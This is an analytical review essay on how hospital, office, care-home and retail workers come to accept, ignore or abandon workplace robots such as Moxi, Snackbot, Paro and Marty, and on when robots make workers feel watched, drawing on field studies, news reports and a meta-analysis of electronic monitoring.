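Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues (2012) found in *Hospital robot at work* that hospital staff could see a mobile robot as an alien, a machine, a worker or a work partner, and that their view could change, for example as they came to work more closely with it. Because views can change while the unit stays the same, the type of unit probably does not fully explain how staff react.

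Ljungblad told the magazine Scienceline (2013) about one such change, involving RobCab, a robot that carried blood samples. At first the nurses didn't much like having it there and saw it as a potential obstacle, and chocolate didn't change their minds. They came to accept it as its work gave them more time for individual patients, and one of them nicknamed it Kermit. RobCab also mostly kept out of their way, unlike the TUG on the oncology ward.

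These nurses got used to the robot and found that it saved them a chore. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024), a review of 40 publications on hospital employees and robots, found evidence that both matter. It sorted the publications' findings into seven barriers and seven facilitators. In nine publications, early scepticism or neglect decreased once people were familiar with the robot. The most common theme, found in 19 publications, was whether the robot was of practical help. Four reported that staff would put up with some inconvenience if the robot helped them.

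The Danish basement case suggests that usefulness matters more than familiarity. After four years with the robot, half of the kitchen staff had learned that they were better off pulling the carts themselves. Familiarity probably helps mainly by replacing guesses with experience. Nurses will become more favourable if a robot is more reliable than they expected, and kitchen staff will become less favourable if it gets in their way more than they expected. This is only a plausible reading, because the two cases involve different robots in different hospitals, but it fits both better than the idea that anxiety simply wears off.

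Rasmussen and colleagues also concluded that organisational matters are at the core of most barriers. Their review covers only work published since 2009, so it supports Mutlu and Forlizzi without counting their study again. Ljungblad's study isn't among the 40 publications reviewed either. However, the review covers surgical, social and other robots as well as delivery robots, and nine of the 40 publications are reviews, so some evidence may be counted twice. Most of the publications focus on nurses. Only four list cleaning, kitchen, service or technical staff among the robots' users, although these staff often load the robots and get them moving again when they stop.

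### The work of keeping a robot working

A robot that carries a blood sample from a ward to a laboratory saves somebody a walk, but it also creates tasks that didn't exist when a porter carried the sample. Someone has to meet the robot and set up its trip, someone else has to meet it at the laboratory, and often someone has to clean it afterwards. When it gets stuck, someone has to find it. Employers seldom include these tasks in job descriptions, so the work tends to fall to whoever is nearest.

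*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) estimates how much staff time delivery robots take up. It uses a computer simulation built from 33,079 real transport requests at the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany, with two robots added. In the model, loading and handing over a sample takes the same time whether a person or a robot carries it, but a robot trip adds about two minutes of coordination and two minutes of cleaning. Staff also have to walk to the robot at both ends, and one trip in 50 has a fault that takes 12 minutes on average to fix. A robot therefore has to save well over four minutes of carrying before the hospital gains any staff time. A person in the model walks around 300 metres on level ground in four minutes.

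The robots could still save staff time. Under one rule, the dispatching software sent a robot if it could meet the deadline and workers were free to load and receive it. Robots then took about 12 per cent of requests and saved about 205 minutes of staff time a day, in a hospital whose porters work a combined 496 hours a day. But the robots were slower than people, and average lateness, weighted towards urgent samples, nearly doubled compared with having people carry everything.

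Under another rule, the software used robots only when it predicted that they would reduce delays. Of these robot trips, 46 per cent began when no porter was free, compared with 18 per cent when the software chose trips at random. Delays build up when everyone is busy, so that was when the software sent robots and the robots called staff for help. Siwek and Świetlicka then added a requirement for idle workers at both ends of the trip. This halved the number of calls to staff and also reduced lateness, mostly because the hospital used the robots less.

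This resembles the problem on the oncology ward, except that here the scheduling software determines who gets interrupted. Siwek and Świetlicka cite research that links interruptions of nurses to medication errors, so a nurse who ignores a robot's announcement while preparing a dose may be doing the right thing. Their model doesn't measure annoyance, and its service times are assumptions. It also represents a hospital where porters spend only about a fifth of their time on deliveries, and robots might do better where transport is a bottleneck.

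Robots can also save time overall while shifting work from one group to another. Porters walk less, but ward and laboratory staff may have to load, unload and clean the robots. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) describes a 2011 study by Summerfield and colleagues in which a hospital used TUG robots in intensive care and cut the time between checking a medicine and delivering it. But Rasmussen and colleagues list the same study among those in which robots increased workload and errors and forced staff to take on new tasks. A pharmacy manager looking at delivery times and an intensive care nurse looking at workload could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the robot.

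In the Danish basement, the robots created extra work for the kitchen staff they were supposed to help. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found that the staff had become the robots' caretakers. The porters and everyone else in the basement also had to help, since the robots could only get through if people moved aside and kept boxes off the floor. Many people did not know this and blocked the robots by leaving things in the hallway as they always had.

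Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, extended this research to three Danish hospitals and again found unrealistic expectations and added work for staff. She recommends that hospitals decide which employees are responsible for the robots and provide suitable infrastructure and dedicated support staff. This would be fairer to the kitchen staff, but it would also add to the budget and might make the robots look like a worse investment than they did when kitchen staff looked after them at no extra cost.

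Some hospitals plan for much of this work from the start. In 2022, ChristianaCare, an American health system, began a three-year trial of three robots across more than 80 inpatient units. The hospital had decided who would do the work. Nurses led it, with help from pharmacy, IT, operations, facilities and the suppliers, among others.

### Why responsibility is hard to assign on a ward

The 2026 nursing study is based on 53 hours of observing staff, over 16 sessions, at a large teaching hospital in New England. The sessions covered an emergency department, intensive care, a unit for patients before and after surgery, and a general ward. The researchers had also hoped to study how nurses used robots, but they saw so few examples that they concentrated on what might get in a robot's way, and counted 78 barriers.

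Staff in Mutlu and Forlizzi's medical units would have recognized many of these conditions. Nurses constantly switched tasks amid competing alarms, and the corridors and rooms were cramped and cluttered. One unit was a long, narrow hallway, another was U-shaped, and a third was spread over two floors, so a robot that worked well in one might struggle in another. The researchers concluded that staff in one unit may dislike a technology that another unit in the same hospital welcomes. They predicted this from working conditions and did not measure reactions to a robot, but they reached much the same view as Mutlu and Forlizzi from a quite different starting point.

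The emergency department had spent $23,000 tethering shared cables together so that nurses wouldn't take them, but after about two weeks, people had cut many of them loose with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their patient first, even at the expense of other nurses. A nurse who would cut a cable for her own patient is unlikely to leave that patient to free a robot carrying another ward's supplies, even if she doesn't dislike robots.

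The study recommends robots for background tasks away from the bedside, which is reasonable because a late linen cart is less dangerous than a mistake with a patient. But the Danish robots got in the porters' way even when towing cutlery through a basement. Unit managers also helped choose whom the New England researchers watched, and all the sessions took place during the day. At night the corridors might be clearer, but there would probably be fewer people to help a stuck robot.

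*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* is cautious about design, and *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) is similarly cautious about performance figures, noting that results from one hospital don't transfer directly to another unless the workflow and resources are comparable. Wards also differ, so the same probably applies when a hospital has had a successful trial on one floor and is thinking of buying robots for the others.

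### Moxi in the Seattle area

Diligent Robotics, a company in Austin, Texas, designed its robot Moxi for hospitals from the beginning. Moxi is about 5 feet tall, weighs 300 pounds and has LED eyes. Unlike the TUG, it has an arm for opening doors and operating lifts, so it should need less help. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington State, tried it at several hospitals and had 14 robots at the peak. Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup used it from the summer of 2023 until July 2024, and Tacoma General stopped using it in August 2025.

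Nurses at both hospitals described the robot to reporters for Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* (2026). Diligent and MultiCare replied in written statements. Diligent's co-founder Andrea Thomaz had explained the robot's design to Seattle Met in 2023.

| Issue | Nurses' accounts | Statements from Diligent or MultiCare |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around | Moxi got lost, called for help at lift buttons and ended up with a human escort | Diligent counted over 100,000 autonomous lift rides by 2024; MultiCare helped it "refine elevator integration" |
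| Need for the robot | The hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for moving things between floors | Moxi makes bulkier deliveries with several stops, which tubes can't handle |
| Safety nearby | Moxi wedged a nurse into the corner of a lift, and she had to ride to its floor | The arm stops if anyone comes too close |
| Human support | An escort defeated the purpose of having a robot | Diligent kept engineers on site to make improvements quickly |
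| End of the trial | Nurses had almost completely stopped using it | Management told Tacoma staff that use "was not extensive" |

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Diligent's figure of a hundred thousand successful lift rides leaves out failed attempts, and there could have been many. The safety feature concerns Moxi's arm, but the nurse in the lift was stuck behind its body. The engineers Diligent was proud to have on site may have been the escorts the nurses joked about. Nurses and management agree on the most important point, that staff hardly used the robot.

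The nurses' reasons fit the earlier fieldwork. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan, said she and her colleagues didn't send blood samples with Moxi because they feared it wouldn't reach the laboratory in time. They would then have had to discard the samples and repeat the tests, delaying care for critically ill patients. RobCab had won nurses over with the same kind of errand, so the task itself wasn't the problem. In intensive care, the harm from one late sample can outweigh the benefit of many successful deliveries, and Lapkin's hospital already had pneumatic tubes for sending samples.

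Some nurses also considered what else the money could have bought. Ruth Gelbach, another nurse at Good Samaritan, said Moxi arrived while nurses were asking the hospital to hire extra staff to cover their breaks. To her, the hospital seemed to think robots were worth spending money on and nurses weren't. MultiCare said it had brought in Moxi to support nurses. In those circumstances, nurses might not have welcomed even a reliable robot.

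This evidence comes from a few nurses at two hospitals, some of whom spoke anonymously. The nurses' union was hardly neutral, since it later published a mock obituary for Moxi that called for investment in safe staffing. Stephanie Jesso, a systems engineer at Binghamton University, examined Reddit posts about the robot and found that all 19 users who claimed direct experience of it were negative. However, people whose robot works well have little reason to post about it.

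Diligent says that nearly 100 Moxis have worked in more than 25 hospital systems and completed over 1.3 million tasks, but a count of tasks doesn't show how often someone had to help or whether the deliveries saved anyone time. One early trial found that Moxi delivered medicines four times as fast as before, but the earlier speed was an anecdotal estimate by staff. When Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi, five confirmed that they still did and the others didn't reply. Moxi may well suit some of those five, perhaps because they have simpler buildings or calmer units, but nobody has published a ward-by-ward comparison that would show it.

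The Good Samaritan nurses did find a use for Moxi. They dressed it in a wig and had it carry snacks, which could arrive late without anyone having to repeat a patient's blood test. One nurse said they used it to send candy to other floors more often than for anything else.

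## Do workers get used to a social robot?

Twelve years before Moxi arrived at Good Samaritan, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University sent another robot around an office building with snacks and studied the same people for weeks to see how their reactions changed.

Snackbot, the robot in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012), was 4.5 feet tall, with wheels, a moving head and a mouth of LED lights that could smile or frown. From February to June 2011 it delivered fruit and sweets on one floor of a computer science building, three afternoons a week. Twenty-one people used the service: eleven graduate students, eight staff, a postdoctoral researcher and a faculty member. Each could order for two months, because the robot couldn't serve them all in one afternoon. They placed 261 orders. Participants met the robot nine times on average, for just over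 a minute each time, so they had about ten minutes of contact over two months in which to get used to it.

Snackbot could find its own way to an office and avoid obstacles, but a hidden operator controlled much of its other behavior. Watching through the robot's camera, the operator chose each line of speech from a script, moved the head and mouth, drove the robot when navigation failed, and opened the hallway doors. Participants wondered how autonomous the robot was, but none of them thought they were talking to a person through it. So when Snackbot found someone on the phone and promised to come back later, the operator's tact seemed to be the robot's own. The scripts limited this impression, because the robot laughed or said it had no idea when no line fitted what a participant had said.

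### From excitement to routine

Participants said their excitement wore off after two or three visits. After that, the visits became a routine, which some people looked forward to. One participant was in a meeting with the boss when the robot came down the hall, and ran out to be at the right door in time.

The participant who ran out of a meeting would have got the snack anyway, so running out is better evidence of liking the robot than ordering free food is. If someone was out, the research team hung the order on the office door in a paper bag. People placed 12 orders on average but met the robot only nine times, so perhaps a quarter of the snacks were delivered this way.

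As people got used to the visits, they began to see the robot as more than a delivery service. It reminded one woman of a former coworker who used to stop by and make sure she took a break. Another participant was sometimes too cranky to talk and wanted to grab the snack and leave, but felt bad about that and stayed.

After four deliveries, Snackbot's script for half the participants began to mention their past dealings with the robot, such as their favourite snack or how often it had broken down in front of them. One of these participants felt sorry for Snackbot when it said it was embarrassed about its breakdowns, and was shocked to notice that she was reacting to it as if it were a person. On its last visit, she left a torch battery on its tray in case it ran out of power.

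She had also believed that Snackbot could recognise people, until she saw it ask a closed door to let it pass. Participants' reactions to such failures depended on what they wanted from the robot. One who had become attached to Snackbot found its talking to a door sad and undignified. Another enjoyed the clumsiness and thought a smoother robot would have been less fun.

Five of the 21 never saw the point of the conversation. One called the robot "an ATM that dispenses snacks", and another pointed out that people don't chat with room service in a hotel. But all but one of the 21, including at least four of these five, said they liked the service and the robot.

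### What coworkers did to one another

Snackbot spoke to people at their office doors, and officemates and passersby listened in throughout the study, long after the novelty had worn off. They learned what the robot could understand and how to treat it. One woman used to tell it to go away and took her snack before it had finished speaking. After overhearing a colleague wish it a good day, she decided she should be nicer, and recordings of later visits show that she was.

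Some people also began to defend the robot. When Snackbot asked one participant which rooms to show visitors on a tour, the participant replied that somebody would probably program that. An officemate said, "Now you've gone and made Snackbot feel bad." The participant knew that Snackbot had no feelings, but apologised to it on the next visit. The participant told the researchers that the relationship with Snackbot was partly a relationship with the other people watching.

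In one hallway, where five participants had offices, people decided that the robot had a crush on one of them. It went to her door first, seemed to talk to her longest, and once asked for her at somebody else's office. The order of visits was mechanical, the asking was a mistake, and recordings show that the robot spoke as many words to her as to anyone else. She felt a little jealous when it complimented another woman on always being in her office. People in this hallway usually kept to themselves, but on "Snackbot days" they came out and laughed together. In a shared laboratory elsewhere on the floor, when the robot brought deliveries for absent colleagues, participants impersonated them, and one tried an Australian accent.

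Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and the crush and the jealousy come mainly from a single hallway. The recordings give some evidence that people warmed to the robot. The average share of participants who made comments that treated it as one of the group, such as calling it a friend, rose from 13 per cent in the first four visits to 25 per cent in later ones. Lee and colleagues also write that people smiled more over time and less often took a snack before the robot offered it, but the averages they print for both results show the opposite. They may have swapped the two periods by mistake, but as printed, neither result is reliable evidence for or against people warming to the robot.

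People were also polite to Snackbot partly because of its design. The script gave them no easy way to end a conversation, so they stood and waited for it to finish. One man found crashes awkward because the robot might turn away with his cookie still on the tray, and if he reached for it, colleagues would ask why he was stealing from Snackbot. Anyone counting polite exchanges could have recorded his patience as acceptance. All the participants thought the robot should detect when they were busy, and the nurses on the oncology ward had the same complaint about the TUG.

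### What the free snacks may hide

Participants received free snacks as payment for completing surveys, giving interviews and letting the robot record them. All had volunteered, and none had helped develop Snackbot, but the robot came from their own university and engineers were close by when it broke down. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that free food may have raised satisfaction, and that some of the new habits might have disappeared in a longer study.

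Unlike the kitchen staff in the Danish basement, the participants also did almost none of the work of keeping their robot running. The researchers loaded the tray, opened the doors and dealt with the crashes, and nobody's job depended on the deliveries. The Snackbot study shows that office workers can stay fond of a social robot for two months if it brings them something pleasant and requires very little from them. Participants had expected something like a cart, but the study did not compare Snackbot with an ordinary cart carrying the same free fruit, so it is unclear how much of the goodwill was for the robot.

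### Three robots in a Japanese care home

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, which he calls Sakura, while it tried out three robots. The home had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all of them had some dementia or a serious physical disability. According to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, each trial lasted six weeks. The staff had not asked for the robots but had to make them work.

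Hug was a heavy lifting machine. A care worker manoeuvred a resident over its arm, pressed a button to raise them and wheeled them to a bed, chair or toilet. The care workers did all the lifting by hand and over 80 per cent of them reported back pain, so Hug seemed the most likely of the three to succeed. But the care workers turned against it almost at once. In *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Wright recalls them saying that it looked scary and that residents wouldn't like it. A couple of residents found it uncomfortable, but others said it was fine. Staff wanted to care with their own hands, and Wright recounts in Danely's *Relatives and Robots* that one told him the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage".

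Hug was also inconvenient. Staff couldn't leave it in a corridor, where a resident might trip over it or press the button, so they had to fetch it for every lift and put it back afterwards. Their wish to lift by hand was probably a real reason for rejecting it, since they also passed up slings, which are simpler, but the inconvenience alone might have been enough.

Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and can learn its name, had a much better start. Staff thought it was cute and expected it to need little attention. Within days, one man had found the zip under its fur and was trying to take the skin off. A woman began putting Paro to bed and crying as she talked to it, and eventually refused to eat or sleep without it. Staff moved the seal away from the man and limited how long residents could play with it. They still found it cute, but quite often they just put it out of reach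 because supervising it took time.

Pepper, a white humanoid about four feet tall, led exercise sessions. Residents at the back couldn't see it well and many couldn't make out its high voice, so they didn't follow its movements. A care worker had to stand beside it, copying its gestures and repeating its words. Staff enjoyed having Pepper, but they had to explain it to the residents every day and restart it when it failed. In the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018), a manager at SoftBank Robotics, which makes Pepper, said that some workers found it hard to set up and wanted it to move around by itself.

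Wright argues that the robots added to the work and also took some of the skill out of it. Leading an exercise session had meant talking with residents and responding to them, but now it meant imitating a machine. However, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2022), in *Social Robots in Aged Care*, cite trials elsewhere of Nao, a smaller humanoid, in which staff who were shy about leading exercises in public were relieved to let the robot do it. Care workers who enjoy an activity may well want something different from a robot than those who dread it.

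At the end, Sakura's director decided none of the three robots saved enough time to be worth adopting. When care workers learned what the robots cost, some asked why the money couldn't go toward their pay. But they weren't hostile to technology in general. The home already used iPads for its records and later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job the care workers disliked.

The British church workers made a similar distinction when Blair and colleagues asked them about their proposed robot. Front-line staff were tired of stopping visitors who came in with drinks, and some would have been happy to leave the welcome desk to a machine. Members of the clerical team thought a person should welcome visitors. A volunteer who disliked working at the desk pointed out that a colleague might love it. Blair and colleagues warn that if a robot takes over what volunteers enjoy and leaves them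 the repetitive work, some may quit. These interviews can't show whether the workers would get used to a robot, but they suggest that the care workers' objection to Hug was not limited to Japan or nursing. People may welcome a robot that takes over a chore and still object to one that takes over work they value.

Wright mostly describes the robots from the staff's viewpoint, and residents may have lost something when the care workers put the seal out of reach. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, argues that the residents' reactions suggest Paro might have done better than the care team and Wright judged. This seems a fair point about Paro's value as therapy, but the care workers' decision is still understandable, since they had to deal with a woman who wouldn't eat without the robot.

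### Bought, then left in a cupboard

Sakura only borrowed its robots, but homes that bought them seem to have had a similar experience. Wright interviewed robot companies and managers and staff at several Japanese care homes, and found substantial evidence that people largely stopped using the robots within a few months. He doesn't say how many homes there were, and the interviews depend on people's memories. Still, companies that sell care robots have little reason to admit that their customers stopped using them.

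Staff can stop using a robot even when they think it helps. Yuan and colleagues describe an interview study in which care staff agreed that Paro helped residents but dropped it from their routines. Paro was often unavailable, and staff had little training in how to use it. They also worried about hygiene and were afraid of breaking a device that costs about $6,000. An attitude survey in that home could have shown strong acceptance of a robot that staff had stopped using.

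Sales and adoption figures are unreliable for the same reason. A 2019 study of more than 9,000 Japanese elder-care facilities found that about 10 per cent had introduced any care robot. Wright thinks actual use was probably lower, and Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, notes that fewer than half of the care staff in those facilities found the robots useful. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) gives the share of nursing homes reporting any type of robot as 26 per cent, up from 17.6 per cent in 2016. The two figures may cover different kinds of facility and use different definitions of a robot, and neither measures how many of the machines were still in use.

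Larger studies give a more favourable picture than Sakura does. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes research using 2017 survey data from about 860 Japanese nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may have more money or worse staff shortages than other homes, or differ in other ways, so the researchers relied on differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots. More generous subsidies encouraged homes to buy robots for reasons that had less to do with their own circumstances. The researchers found that robots eased staffing problems without replacing workers.

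This is a useful check on generalising from one home, but "robot" here includes sensors that alert staff when a resident has slipped out of bed. Staff don't have to fetch a sensor, explain it to residents or stand next to it repeating its words, as they do with Pepper, so they could easily get used to bed sensors without ever getting used to Pepper.

### A robot that comes and goes

Unusually, a 2025 trial removed a social robot and then brought it back. In *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, Haba, Miyashita and colleagues studied 49 staff at two Japanese facilities in a region recovering from an earthquake and floods. They placed a LOVOT, a small, warm robot that moves by itself and responds to touch, in the staff areas of three units. Over ten weeks, each unit alternated between two weeks without the robot and two weeks with it, starting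 and ending without it. Staff could stroke the robot, pick it up or ignore it.

If staff had been interested in the robot only because it was new, they should have touched it less by the second visit. On a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily), the median answer for how often they touched it fell from 3 to 1 in the general care unit but rose from 2 to 3 in the dementia unit. Haba and colleagues measured many things, which makes chance differences more likely, and neither change was statistically significant after they corrected for this. The general care unit had also had a COVID-19 outbreak between the two visits, which may have made staff busier and less willing to handle a shared object. The robot made no measurable difference to staff wellbeing.

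LOVOT doesn't hold conversations, so the trial has little bearing on robots that use language models. Snackbot is more relevant. Its designers kept changing the topics because they thought people would lose interest in the same lines. A language model could supply new lines indefinitely, and might keep people interested for longer than a script. But the participants who saw Snackbot as an ATM weren't asking for better conversation, and fluent talk doesn't help someone who is trying to get back to work.

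### Liking, indifference and quiet abandonment

When complaints about a robot have stopped after a few months and nobody blocks its way, the staff may like it, use it as indifferently as a photocopier, or have quietly abandoned it. Counting complaints can't distinguish these cases, and a questionnaire may not help much either, as with the staff who approved of Paro but didn't use it. Managers can learn more by watching what people do when using the robot is optional or inconvenient.

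| What to observe | Liking | Indifference | Quiet abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after the trial team has left | Continues even when people have an alternative | Continues while it is convenient or compulsory | Falls close to zero |
| The robot is away for a week | People ask when it is coming back | People find another way to do its task | Work goes on as before |
| The robot gets stuck | Someone helps without needing anything from it | Someone helps if they are waiting for a delivery | It stays there until a technician or manager comes |

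These are predictions from the cases above, not a tested scale, and each observation can mislead on its own. Management may have made the robot compulsory, and a nurse who likes it may be too busy to free it. The most useful combination is probably a log of who starts each use, kept for several months, and a planned period without the robot. The log can identify abandonment, and the period without the robot can help separate people who like it from those who merely find it convenient. If use has fallen, someone also has to ask why, because a log can't show whether a care worker is bored with Paro or has put it on a shelf to protect a resident.

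By these standards, at least some of the Snackbot participants liked the robot, since they went out of their way to meet it even though the snack would have come anyway. Those who saw it as an ATM seem closer to indifferent. At Sakura, staff openly rejected Hug and were quietly abandoning Paro. LOVOT is harder to classify. Haba and colleagues twice took it away from each unit and could have asked whether anyone missed it, but their questionnaires during those weeks covered only health and wellbeing.

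## When do workers feel watched by a robot?

Snackbot carried a camera and a microphone on its chest and recorded almost every conversation it had at people's office doors. Any robot that moves among employees needs sensors to avoid running into them. Whether the robot also puts employees under surveillance depends on what happens to the data.

People use the word "watched" for four different things: a robot's sensors detect a worker, the robot records her, somebody identifies her from the recording, or her employer uses it to judge her. Suppose a nurse steps aside to let a cleaning robot pass. If the robot navigates by laser scanner, it may detect only an obstacle about as wide as a person and store nothing. If it stores video, it has recorded her. Her face, her badge or the ward's rota would then identify her, and a manager could ask why she was in the corridor at that time. These robots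 look much the same to her, so she may worry about one that stores nothing or relax around one whose video her manager checks every evening.

### From the aisle to the manager

Marty, a six-foot, pillar-shaped robot with googly eyes, patrols supermarket aisles for spills and rubbish. WBUR (2019) reported that at a Stop & Shop in Quincy, Massachusetts, Marty's cameras photographed a price tag that had fallen in front of the Easter candy. A worker hundreds of miles away, at a site run by the company TaskUs, looked at the picture and confirmed that there was a problem. Marty then played a recorded warning in English and Spanish, and a shop employee cleared the floor.

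A clerk restocking that shelf could have worried about three things. The robot's camera might photograph her kneeling among the boxes. A stranger at TaskUs might then see the picture, although she could reasonably have assumed that only software would. Back in the store, anyone who compared the time of the warning with the time of the clean-up could tell how quickly staff had responded. A robot could produce that record of their work even if it photographed only the floor.

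At Giant Food Stores, a chain with the same owner, Marty had a notice on its back that read "This store is monitored by Marty for your safety" and explained that the robot captures images to report hazards to employees (Fortune, 2019). A reader would not learn from it that a person at another company might look at the images first, as happened in Quincy.

Marty made some people uneasy. The Counter's *Stop & Shop now has big, goofy-looking robots patrolling its aisles* describes questions about surveillance raised on behalf of employees and customers, and some customers wondered on Twitter whether the robot was watching them. The objection from the store workers' union, Local 1445, was about jobs. The union's Carvalho told WBUR (2019) that, unlike union members, Marty doesn't eat and wouldn't be shopping at Stop & Shop after its shift.

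Walmart's shelf-scanning robots took far more pictures. Each had 15 cameras, according to Bloomberg's *Walmart Expands Its Robotic Workforce to 650 Additional Stores* (2020). They looked for missing and mislabelled products, and the results went to management. Martin Hitch of Bossa Nova Robotics, which made the robots, told The Robot Report's *Bossa Nova Robotics Shelf-Scanning Robots* that the data helped improve how workers unloaded delivery trucks. The scans therefore also provided information about the people who filled the shelves, though only as a group and not as individuals.

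In the Daily Herald's *As Walmart turns to robots*, employees at half a dozen automated Walmarts complained of nagging alerts, a faster pace and duller work. Some gave the robots name tags, and some swore at them. Customers were the ones spooked by the six-foot scanner creeping down the aisle. The article contains no complaint from a worker about being filmed. Shop workers may be so used to security cameras that a few more made no difference, or the reporter may not have asked. But the alerts came through handheld devices that most workers had to carry, so the robots' pictures affected them many times a shift without their having to think about the cameras.

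Patrol robots differ because their main job is recording. Popular Science's *This egg-shaped security robot is now roaming hospitals* describes hospitals using Knightscope robots as mobile security cameras. Critics in the article worry about extra scrutiny of groups that the police already watch closely, but this is a prediction about the public, not a report from nurses. Knightscope says that only video of incidents and anomalies goes for review, while the rest goes into storage. That limits who sees a nurse crossing the car park on an ordinary night, but a manager investigating a complaint might still want the stored video. The company also argues that people can't expect privacy in a public place. That argument applies better to a visitor than to an employee, who has to cross the car park every shift and whose employer hired the robot.

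### Recorded by a robot they liked

Lee and colleagues' Snackbot study is better evidence than any of the shop reports, because the researchers describe exactly what the robot recorded. They have audio of 175 conversations and video of 161. Some recordings are missing because someone accidentally switched off the recording one day and the camera pointed away a few times. The hidden operators also watched and listened live.

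The researchers knew who everyone was and recorded who was in their office when Snackbot came by. The robot could then use this record to make small talk, telling some workers how many times it had come by while they were out. In another setting, a log of who is at their desk at half past two on a Monday would look like attendance monitoring.

Lee and colleagues asked all 21 participants at the end whether they had any concerns about the service, and report no objections to the camera or microphone. Some participants felt self-conscious, but this was because of the people in the hallway. One said there was a bit of a spotlight on you when the robot came to your door and others could overhear. One participant refused to let the interviewer record the final interview, although their conversations with the robot had been recorded for two months.

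The absence of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants had to accept recording to get the snacks, so anyone who minded could have declined to take part. Onlookers often appeared in the recordings too, but Lee and colleagues mention only participants' consent. Most importantly, they give no sign that anyone used the recordings to assess people's work. They acknowledge that recording may have changed how people behaved, so people may have been more polite to Snackbot because they were on camera.

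People may also feel concern without acting on it. *Is There a Privacy Paradox in the Workplace?* (2020) tested this with 210 employees in a real company. The employees had greater privacy concerns about service robots than about people, but these concerns did not match how much information they withheld. A manager who saw staff chatting freely to a robot could easily, and wrongly, conclude that nobody minded.

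Movement doesn't necessarily make people more guarded either. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* compared how older people protected their privacy around different monitoring devices. The researchers expected a mobile robot to prompt the most precautions, since its body is a constant reminder of the monitoring, but people took more precautions around a camera. One possible reason is that a camera has no other obvious purpose. The participants were not at work and had no boss to worry about, so the result may not hold for a warehouse. Still, it suggests that a friendly robot could collect more information than a camera on the wall.

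One remedy is to tell people what data a robot collects. Grasso, Willamowski and Park (2024), in *Investigating limits and effectiveness of privacy conversations*, studied letting people ask about data collection by service robots in an office. Talking to a robot or a virtual agent showed promise, although the technology was limited and people sometimes preferred to ask a human. That preference seems sensible because, although a robot can list its sensors, only a person with some authority can promise what managers will do with the data.

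### What other monitoring does to workers

There is little direct evidence about robots, but researchers have studied other electronic monitoring since the 1980s. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 233 results from 70 independent samples. It expresses each result as a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means monitoring made no difference.

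| Outcome | All studies | Field | Laboratory | Monitoring with feedback | Monitoring without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The overall effects on stress and satisfaction are small but reliable, and there is no sign of an effect on performance. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would put about 54 per cent of the monitored workers above the median for stress, against 46 per cent of the others. Monitoring also had a small positive correlation (0.09) with the counterproductive behaviour that employers often introduce it to prevent, such as working less than agreed or wasting the firm's resources.

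Monitoring was more strongly linked to stress when the system gave workers feedback. The correlation was 0.27 with feedback, which would put about 61 per cent of monitored staff above the median for stress, and close to zero without it. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where workers had performance targets and −0.08 where they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the workplaces may explain part of the gap. Still, they fit the complaints of the Walmart workers, who objected to the alerts telling them what to do next and not to the cameras that triggered them.

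The field studies also have limitations. Most compared existing groups or asked employees how much their employer monitored them, and people under stress may notice monitoring more. Many took place in call centres, where the work is standardised and easy to measure, and half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier. The laboratory studies avoid some of these problems but have others, such as tasks that may not resemble real work. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

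A moving robot could have a larger effect than these figures suggest. A worker can learn where a fixed camera points and have a private conversation somewhere else, but a robot may come round the corner at any time. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarises research in which continuous or unpredictable monitoring had more negative associations. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 student workers and linked close monitoring, including by camera, to lower job satisfaction and commitment.

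The effect could also be smaller. A delivery robot passes a nurse in a few seconds, while call-centre software can log an agent's entire shift. People can usually see or hear a robot coming, and its sensors mostly pick up walls. The monitoring studies probably overstate the harm if the robot uses its data only to navigate, but they may be a fair guide if the data reaches a supervisor who sets targets. In that case, how the supervisor uses the data probably matters more than the robot's physical form.

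### Operators nobody can see

The screen on a Texai telepresence robot showed who was driving it, but locals still felt uneasy when a pilot's face stayed on an idle robot. A humanoid doesn't have to show its operator at all. Particle.news' *Behind the Humanoid Robot Hype*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes an "Expert mode" in NEO, 1X's home humanoid, that lets 1X employees control it remotely. Industry figures are also discussing central hubs of remote operators in lower-wage countries.

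Remote operation would make it hard for workers to know who is present. A care worker who swears in front of a humanoid may think she is alone with a machine when an operator on another continent can hear her. Snackbot's hidden operators were in a similar position. Nobody came to harm, but those operators were researchers following a script, and the participants had agreed to be recorded. A resident whom the care worker is helping to undress may not have agreed to be watched or recorded.

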